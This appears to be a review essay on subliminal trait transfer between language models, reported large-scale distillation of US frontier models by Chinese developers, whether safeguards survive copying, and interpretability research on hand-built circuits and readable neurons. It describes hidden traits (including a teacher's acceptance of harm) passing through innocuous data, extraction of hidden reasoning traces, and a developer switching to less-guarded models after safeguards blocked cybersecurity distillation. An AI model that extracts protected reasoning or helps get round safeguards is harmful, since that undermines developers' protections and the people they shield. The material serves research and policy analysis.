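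Blank and colleagues studied Qwen and OLMo models to find the reason. They tested whether adding a trait's steering vector to one model helped it predict numbers that the other had written under the influence of the same trait. The vectors reliably helped a model predict its own numbers, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's. This fits the idea that the signal is specific to each model. However, the researchers did not train students of one model on the other's text, and a trained student might still find a signal that these vectors miss.

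*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, from October 2026, gives the best evidence that a shared starting point isn't necessary for a trait to transfer. The experiments used families of models that differ in known ways, such as initial weights or the order of training data. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favored an animal, while control students trained on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and by how much such students typically beat their matched control.

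| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row far more often than chance would explain. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures and training data, 774 students beat every control, and more than 229 would do so by chance only one time in 20. The effect was much smaller than between copies of the same model, so an experiment with a few students could easily miss it.

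The same paper also reports experiments with on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage. The text mentioned no animals, but the teacher's probabilities included those for "bear" and other animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some remained between copies of the same model. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore have come from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names.

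The two sides of this dispute conflict less than they seem to. Cloud and colleagues proved that a shared starting point is enough for a first step in the right direction, but not that it is necessary. Models trained separately on human writing may also organize some knowledge in similar ways, which would let a weak signal pass between them.

### Attitudes to harm in science answers

A teacher's traits may transfer between model families more easily through its ordinary answers than through the numbers it generates. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people to achieve its goal, and the other learned to avoid that risk. Both then answered the same questions, mostly about science, and the researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. The resulting training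 data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

Tang and Yen trained students from three other models on these answers. Most became better at answering such questions, and they also took on their teacher's attitude. The researchers measured that attitude in scenarios where a model managing an operation has to choose between its goal and people's safety. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For a student based on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28% and 52%.

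To find which parts of the answers carried the attitude, the researchers excluded different positions from the loss. The table shows the percentage-point difference in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students.

| Positions left out | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| As many random positions | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Divergence tokens made up only about 2% of the text, and many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". They carried a large part of the attitude, but not all of it. The difference between the students remained after a third model rewrote the answers. It also remained after further training to prefer safer replies, which made all the students avoid harm more often, but those of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than the others.

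These answers are explanations in English, so they carry more meaning than lists of numbers. A cautious model may explain science slightly differently from a reckless one, and other models that have learned from human writing could pick up the difference even if a human reader would not. This may be why attitudes transferred between model families here when letter counting did not.

The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used Mistral teachers, and Granite students hardly differed. With either family of teachers, there was no consistent pattern in how readily students complied with openly harmful requests.

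### When the signal is there but the student misses it

Data can contain evidence of a teacher's trait even when a student trained on it doesn't acquire the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, showed that a large enough set of a teacher's replies is in principle sufficient to identify its system prompt. The average loss on the replies is lowest when the model's probabilities match the teacher's. The true prompt makes them match exactly, and under mild conditions no other prompt does.

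Searching every possible prompt is impractical, so the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained a list of numbers to take the place of the system prompt, choosing the values that made the teacher's replies most probable. They then asked the model to put this trained prompt into words and kept the sentences that best predicted the replies. When the replies were number sequences written by teachers that each loved a particular animal, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. One recovered prompt began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats."

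The method also worked on data from which students had failed to learn the preference. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual training was a poor way to imitate a system prompt. They added extra tokens to the student's system prompt and trained only the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Both changes strengthened the effect, even in models that had not shown it before.

A model can also take longer in training to become able to receive a trait than to pass one on. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* uses on-policy distillation to compare Pythia models saved at different points in their original training. Teachers made from models saved after 2,000 steps passed a preference for bears to students made from models saved much later. Teachers made from later models had a stronger preference, but passed almost none of it to students made from models saved after 2,000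 steps.

A capable student may need very little from its teacher to pick up a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave students only a judge model's scores for replies the students had written themselves, without any teacher's text or probabilities. The judge's hidden trait passed to the student in 17 of 48 settings, including some in which the replies contained only numbers.

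The random-network experiment gives unusually direct support to claim (a), about copying without understanding. The student learned part of the function even though neither the researchers nor the training text described how the teacher computed it. But the student began as a copy of the model from which the researchers had made the teacher. It had to reproduce a change to an encoding it already shared with the teacher, which is easier than building an encoding from outputs. The lack of a shared encoding may also partly explain why Lee and colleagues' students with random weights did not acquire their teachers' hidden knowledge. A teacher's outputs may contain information that no human reader can see, but whether a student learns it can depend on how the student already encodes what it knows.

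## Reports of distillation from commercial frontier models

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the teacher, the transfer set and the student. During 2026, US companies and government agencies reported that Chinese developers were distilling commercial models without permission and on a far larger scale. The reports include many figures for how much text these developers collected, but almost none for how much ability their models gained from it.

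### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). An exchange is one request and the model's reply. In September, Anthropic accused seven companies and reported much higher counts (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Most of the counts in the table are minimums.

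| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
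| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

According to Anthropic, the February campaigns targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which a model needs to carry out a task in many steps. Moonshot also sought skills in vision and in operating a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. The September report focuses more on reasoning traces, which Anthropic says Alibaba collected from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used to train its Qwen models.

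Some exchanges supplied no new training text. Over ten days in June, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the replies as its own model's and saved at least some of them. The counts therefore measure how much these companies used Claude, not the size of any transfer set.

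The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies in September 2026. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, which is Zhipu's name outside China. They say these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The skills they list range from mathematics and software engineering to legal work, creative writing and customer service. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it made development much faster and cheaper, but give no figures for either.

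Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7, which came out the following month, and GPT-5, which came out in August. DeepSeek may have used these models for later versions of R1 and V3, but the agencies don't distinguish between versions.

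The agencies also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. DW reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, had made the same accusation in July. But Anthropic's September report doesn't corroborate it. The report describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes in detail is one that Zhipu abandoned. The government may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or left out.

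OpenAI made similar accusations in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an operation, first seen in early July, that sought the model reasoning OpenAI hides from customers. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that the company blamed Moonshot. In November, OpenAI published a broader statement on distillation. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the company said it was banning thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others.

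### Responses from China

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a letter Anthropic had sent to US senators about 28.8 million exchanges. Сизов (2026) wrote in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* on July 20 that the Chinese firms had not yet answered the accusations.

The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. In its first direct response, in July, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. After the September advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures, according to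 Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the advisory's claims "unfounded accusations and smears", Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

The Commerce Ministry also accused the United States of double standards. In a longer Chinese version of its September reply, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (Xinhua, 2026), it said that US companies' own technical reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. In at least one clear example, the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026).

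This example supports the ministry's claim that distillation is common, but it doesn't refute the accusation, because a company can use a common technique and still break the terms under which it got the data. Moonshot offers its Kimi models openly to other companies, while Anthropic forbids commercial use of Claude in China.

In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers doubted the specific accusation about Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence, and that some of them credited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic has since published more detail about Moonshot, but outsiders still can't check the records behind it.

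### The case for a large effect

Chinese developers have stayed close to US companies despite having much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

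Distillation could help explain this, because a student benefits from the compute that someone else used to train its teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, describes distillation as one way China is trying to overcome its shortage of advanced chips. Anthropic claimed in February that the Chinese companies' advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from US models.

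Reasoning traces strengthen the argument. The Jamestown Foundation, another US think tank, examined Chinese research papers from 2024 to 2026 and found a deliberate effort to copy frontier models' reasoning, which it considers the most expensive ability to build. In DeepSeek's experiment, a base model improved far more from training on a teacher's solutions, including the reasoning traces, than from reinforcement learning alone.

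The reported quantities are also large enough to matter. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were about as long as the samples in DeepSeek's transfer set, they contained roughly 800 billion tokens, almost 190 times as many as that set.

None of this isolates the effect of distillation, because Chinese developers also have skilled researchers, published methods and chips of their own. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks part of their apparent closeness to frontier models comes from how they approach benchmarks. A developer may also be unable to make good use of 190 times as much text.

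### The case for a modest effect

Lambert responded to Anthropic's February report in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used about 20 billion tokens in the training stage where such text would be useful. Lambert concluded that the two companies had enough to improve their models meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

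His estimate depends heavily on the assumed length. At the average length of DeepSeek's training samples, Moonshot and MiniMax would have had about 88 billion tokens. The amount of data is also only a rough guide to how it affects the student model. The s1 model improved a great deal from 1,000 well-chosen traces, so 150,000 good exchanges could matter. But text from a stronger teacher sometimes makes a student worse.

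Lambert thinks a teacher's text mainly helps a model get started in a new domain, and he gives the example of a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead. A developer could first train its model on a frontier model's solutions to some physics problems. It would then have to write and filter more data, correct the model's behavior and do extensive reinforcement learning before the model could compete with the best Chinese ones. The first step typically uses around a million prompts, which suggests that a developer could use only a small part of 151 million exchanges for it.

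Lambert also thinks Kimi K3 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 for Fable to have influenced it much, which conflicts with the agencies' account. He inferred this from the timeline and didn't have Moonshot's training records.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A model learns from its own attempts at this stage, so another model's text is of little use. Millidge says DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model this way without traces from a teacher model. He adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write solutions, as US companies do, and that they use other models mainly because it is cheaper. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so Millidge has an interest in the dispute too.

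Reinforcement learning can still depend on the training that came before it. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem and learns only from its successes. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the model will solve about 0.6% of the problems at least once and learn almost nothing. If training on a teacher's solutions first raises that chance to 5%, it will solve about 96% of them at least once. Almost all of the later improvement would come from the model's own attempts, but those attempts would have achieved little without the teacher.

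Millidge accepts that a model needs some initial success, but says this is rarely what holds developers back. A model can also get started by training on the best of its own attempts, though this takes more compute. He thinks the harder problems include building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on. But according to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, which contain such tasks. A US model may therefore have contributed to the stage that Millidge considers most important, though by helping with engineering rather than by providing outputs to train on.

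Lambert doubts that models like Claude contribute much as graders during reinforcement learning. He says the reported numbers were very small and probably reflected experiments. His explanation fits DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February better than its 12.1 million in two weeks of July, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of the July exchanges involved grading.

### Counting exchanges and measuring ability

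To measure how much ability came from US models, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without those models' outputs, and keep everything else the same. No such comparison is public. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between countries doesn't identify its cause, and Lambert's estimate covers tokens rather than ability. Lambert also notes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that when a developer uses several teachers at different stages, it is hard to tell what any one teacher contributed.

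Anthropic wrote in September that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it didn't say there how large the gains were. Its separate student-model experiment, like OpenAI's, measured only the advantage of full reasoning over summaries.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both used their reports to argue for export controls. The US government, another accuser, is a rival of China. These interests don't make the accusations false, and Anthropic says other companies' observations confirmed some of its attributions. But the interests are a reason to separate the claim that the exchanges took place from the claim that they explain China's progress. Anthropic describes specific evidence for the first and offers very little for the second.

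The companies' actions are better evidence of how much they value outputs than their statements are. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Zhipu ran 770,609 exchanges in ten days through a system for cleaning reasoning traces. If these accounts are accurate, the companies expected the text to be worth considerable effort and expense.

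The companies that own the teacher models act as if they agree. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. This protection has a drawback for customers, who, as O’Shei points out, pay for the hidden tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

Both sides therefore act as if a model's outputs, especially its reasoning traces, can transfer its capabilities. This fits claim (a), that people can copy a capability without understanding how the teacher encodes it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the developers had Claude's weights, let alone an explanation of them. But controlled experiments are stronger evidence for the claim, because they show what the students learned, not just what their developers hoped they would learn.

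### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic wrote in February that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". It published no measurements with either statement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is more cautious in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), warning that the risk of misuse rises if someone copies a model's capabilities but not its safety measures.

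Anthropic's claim is almost certainly true of safeguards outside the model. A company may block dangerous requests with separate classifiers, check customers' identities and ban accounts. A student trained on the model's replies can't acquire these safeguards, because they aren't part of the model it is imitating.

The claim is less certain for learned behavior, such as refusing to help build a weapon. A student can learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a transfer set of programming tasks may contain hardly any. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, students trained on ordinary replies almost never learned their teachers' triggered refusals. Tang and Yen found that a student can pick up its teacher's attitude to harming people from ordinary science answers, although this had no consistent effect on how students handled openly harmful requests.

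A student's developer also decides what else to teach it. If Anthropic is right about DeepSeek's politically sensitive prompts, DeepSeek was using Claude to teach its models rules that Claude doesn't follow. A developer could add its own safety training too. So a finished model that accepts a harmful request doesn't show that distillation removed a safeguard. Testing that would require giving the same harmful requests to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation. Anthropic's two reports include no such test.

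A Chinese model built without distillation would also lack Claude's safeguards, so the added danger comes from the capability that distillation provides. Anthropic says this capability can include help with biological or cyber attacks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. OpenAI's student experiment offers some support for this. According to 新智元, exact reasoning traces from defensive security tasks taught student models general skills that also apply to attacks. The traces had an advantage over summaries, but after a little reinforcement learning, students trained on summaries did slightly better when limited to a small amount of reasoning.

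A teacher's safeguards can also limit what a student learns, even if the student doesn't inherit them. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the model's safeguards weakened the results. Zhipu's employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker protection. Refusals can keep dangerous answers out of a transfer set, but only if the developer can't get similar answers from another model.

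## Systems built from an understood encoding

Claim (c) is that understanding an encoding gives people no power to create capabilities. The most direct test comes from cases where people worked out how a network does something and then used that description to build a system.

### Curve detectors written by hand

Around 2020, a team at OpenAI tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1, an early image classifier with roughly 10,000 neurons. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the job into working out what each neuron responds to and then reading the weights that connect the neurons. By then, the team understood about 3,000 of the neurons well.

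Ten of these neurons respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Neurons in the first layer detect edges, and later ones combine edges into lines. A curve neuron has positive weights for short lines tangent to its curve. The ten neurons are nearly rotated copies of one another, so a description of one largely describes the others.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used this description to make new curve detectors without any training, whereas the layers Han transplanted between copies of a language model had already been trained. A small Python program set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Olah called this a "clean room reimplementation", meaning that the program's author didn't copy the original weights.

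The researchers then measured how the hand-written and original neurons responded to computer-drawn curves, and the hand-written neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Drawn curves suit this test because, as *Curve Detectors* points out, they are simple to generate, but they are also an easy case. The original neurons handle varied colors and textures much better than the hand-written ones do, and a curve detector is only a small part of an image classifier. Still, the detectors work, and the knowledge needed to write them came from reading a trained network, which shouldn't be possible if claim (c) were true.

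### Compiling a program into weights

Engineers can also choose an encoding themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes the value at each position separately, as feed-forward layers do, and the other gathers values from selected positions, as attention does.

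One program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. Given 7, 2, 5, it counts how many of the others are smaller than each number, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from zero, so a second attention step moves each number to its place and produces 2, 5, 7.

The compiler first lists every value each variable in the program can take. It then makes a block of weights for each operation, often a simple lookup table, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. Finally, it arranges the blocks in layers so that each result is computed before another block uses it. Because the compiler chooses the encoding, anyone can read it. For example, in a compiled model that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current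 token is "x", and one holds the fraction.

Such models are inefficient because each variable keeps its own dimensions even when they are unused. The greater limitation is that someone must already have a program for the task, which an ordinary computer could run without a transformer. Lindner and colleagues wanted networks with known contents on which to test interpretability methods, not new capabilities.

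### Adding on a clock

For some tasks, researchers have identified an algorithm that a network learned in training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, the same task that Behrens and Zdeborová's teacher memorized. They found that their network went beyond memorizing and learned to treat numbers as angles.

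A clock face shows how it works. With 12 in place of 113, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, then combines them using two school formulas:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 9 + 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of 2 on the clock, and 2 is the correct remainder. The logit for each possible answer is the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°, so it is highest for 2.

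The answers next to 2 have logits of 0.87, close to the logit for 2 itself. The network therefore repeats the calculation with other step sizes and adds the results. The table uses steps of 30° and 150°.

| Answer | Steps of 30° | Steps of 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The second step size widens the lead of the correct answer from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five step sizes. Removing any of the five made its predictions worse, while removing other step sizes did no harm. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov gave formulas for the weights of a small network that solves problems of this kind, so people can now set the weights directly instead of training the network.

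### Reading programs out of trained transformers

Working out an algorithm by hand is slow. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated this for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method is in effect the reverse of what Tracr does. It translates a trained network into a very long program, removes the parts that don't affect the program's predictions, and replaces what remains with simple standard operations where possible. They accepted a program if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

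One network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its full translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning cut that to three. The pruned program counts how often each character occurs and gives the highest logit to the most common one.

The method didn't work on every network. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, some networks handled the longer inputs, and the method recovered programs from them. Networks also handled longer inputs for 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as balanced brackets), and the method succeeded on nine of these. It recovered nothing from networks that failed on longer inputs, which may rely on a patchwork of shortcuts that no short program describes. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is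 unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

### Replacing parts of a language model

If a description of part of a language model is good enough, it should be able to replace that part. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They first trained a more readable substitute for the layer, with 32,768 units of which only 32 are active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each unit. Another model then used the explanations to predict how active each unit would be on a given text.

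When these predictions replaced all the real activity, Pythia performed only about as well as it had after seeing 10% to 15% of its training text. Replacing the layer's output with zeros did about as much damage, so the explanations had contributed almost nothing. The substitute layer caused part of the damage; by itself, it set Pythia back to its level after a quarter of its training.

The explanations were too vague about when a unit should be inactive. Even a predictor that correctly identified inactive units 99% of the time would wrongly activate more than 300 of them, ten times as many as should be active. The actual predictor identified them about 80% of the time. Paulo and Belrose's results would have been worse if they had not rescaled the predictions.

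Computer code is more precise than a sentence. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of which tokens an attention head attends to and asked it for a Python program that reproduces the pattern. They did this for 1,664 heads in four models, which cost about $150, and then put the best-fitting programs into three of the models.

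Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity on simple children's stories by 16% on average in the best reported case. On multiple-choice tests, the models did about as well as before with up to 30% to 40% of their heads replaced. Replacing fewer than a tenth of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity more than tenfold.

This is a clear advance on the plain-English explanations, but the heads that were easiest to replace often contributed little. Many attend mainly to the first token whatever the text. In TinyLlama, deleting such heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. The programs also determine only where a head attends. The trained weights still control what information the head takes from those positions and how later layers use it. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best-fitting program was one that Claude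 had written for a different head, which suggests that the programs capture common patterns better than the peculiarities of each head.

### How readable neurons are

For several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were a poor place to look for explanations, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second models to separate the concepts, and studied those.

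In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who had led the work on curve circuits and now works at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% more have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

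Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing. In *Media Monitor*, Potts, who had defended interpretability research against its skeptics, considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of a leading model's internal processing that anyone understands at below 0.01%. Hilton's figure can be consistent with Cammarata's, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of weights turn those responses into an answer.

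Two other papers support the narrower point about neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that explanations in terms of neurons need be no more complicated than explanations in terms of separately learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, which look like unrelated inputs, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases.

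Goodfire also tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to replace them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then switched a neuron off, predicted its strong activity from the description alone and substituted the prediction. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Paulo and Belrose's explanations had repaired almost none, but they replaced a whole layer, which is much harder than replacing one neuron while it is strongly active.

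Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Removing that activity would leave much less to explain. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. A complete account of what a model does with one token therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is readable.

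Olah's other task, reading the weights, may be harder. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a large weight between two readable components can be useless or even harmful, because all components communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions. Someone rebuilding the model would have to know which connections to leave out.

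Readable neurons already give people some control over existing models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons chosen for their meaning steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering redirects abilities that training has already produced, so it is weaker evidence against claim (c) than the hand-written curve detectors are.

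### The two routes compared

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is a fair representative of distillation, since its developers reported both its score and its teacher's.

| What people made | Size | Work involved | Accuracy | What the builder can predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written curve detectors | About 50,000 weights | Studying the original neurons, then writing a small program | Close to the originals on drawn curves | Responses to drawn curves of different sizes and angles |
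| Compiled token counter | Residual stream of 14 numbers | Writing a few lines of RASP | Follows the program | The output for any permitted input, and what each dimension holds |
| Programs for attention heads | A quarter of the heads in models of up to 3 billion parameters | About $150 of AI use, plus setting up the method | Perplexity up 16% on average at best | Roughly where the replaced heads look |
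| DeepSeek's student | 32 billion weights | Collecting and filtering about 800,000 samples from an existing teacher | 72.6% on AIME 2024, against the teacher's 79.8% | Scores on problems like those already tested |

Building from an understood encoding has worked for small, well-defined functions such as detecting curves, sorting short lists and modular addition (adding as on a clock). As of December 2026, it had not produced a language model or anything else with abilities as broad as those of DeepSeek's student model, which has about 640,000 times as many weights as the curve detectors. People have replaced parts of larger models with descriptions, but the rest of each model still came from training.

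The builders of the small systems know much more about what they made. Someone who compiles a model can say before running it how it will treat every permitted input, whereas Han learned that a retrained language model had lost its ability on another kind of text only by testing it there. The attention programs fall in between, because a person can read any one of them but can't yet use them to predict what the whole model will write.

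AI is reducing the human effort that such work takes, as the $150 bill shows, and may expand what the work can achieve. But in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and toward research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributed the change to the urgency of that research, including the need to investigate misbehavior by current models, and not to a finding that full understanding is impossible.

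## Does copying without understanding show that understanding is unnecessary for creating?

Distillation has produced far more capable systems than anyone has built from an understood encoding. It is tempting to treat this success as proof of claim (b), that people can create a capability without understanding how the resulting system encodes it. The argument has three premises:

1. The student gains its teacher's capability, and not just a table of stored answers or an imitation of the teacher's style.
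2. No step of the process uses an understanding of how the teacher or the student encodes the capability.
3. If people can copy a capability without such an understanding, they can also create one without it.

Premises 1 and 2 hold up well for student models that researchers have tested carefully, but Premise 3 doesn't, because copying a model doesn't show where the original came from. Claim (b) therefore needs evidence from how people make teacher models.

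### A table of stored answers

A student could match its teacher on a test just by storing the answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep those replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour.

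When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the reply that comes next in it. After the person's next sentence, it looks for conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

Such a machine would converse as sensibly as a person, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

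Block was arguing against behaviorism, which identifies mental properties with tendencies to behave in certain ways. He quotes Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that to have such a tendency is "not to be in a particular state". For Ryle, calling glass brittle only means that it breaks easily. A capability is close to such a tendency. Block's machine would be capable of conversing for an hour, but in his view it would lack intelligence. A student's scores can therefore support premise 1 without showing that the student is intelligent in Block's sense.

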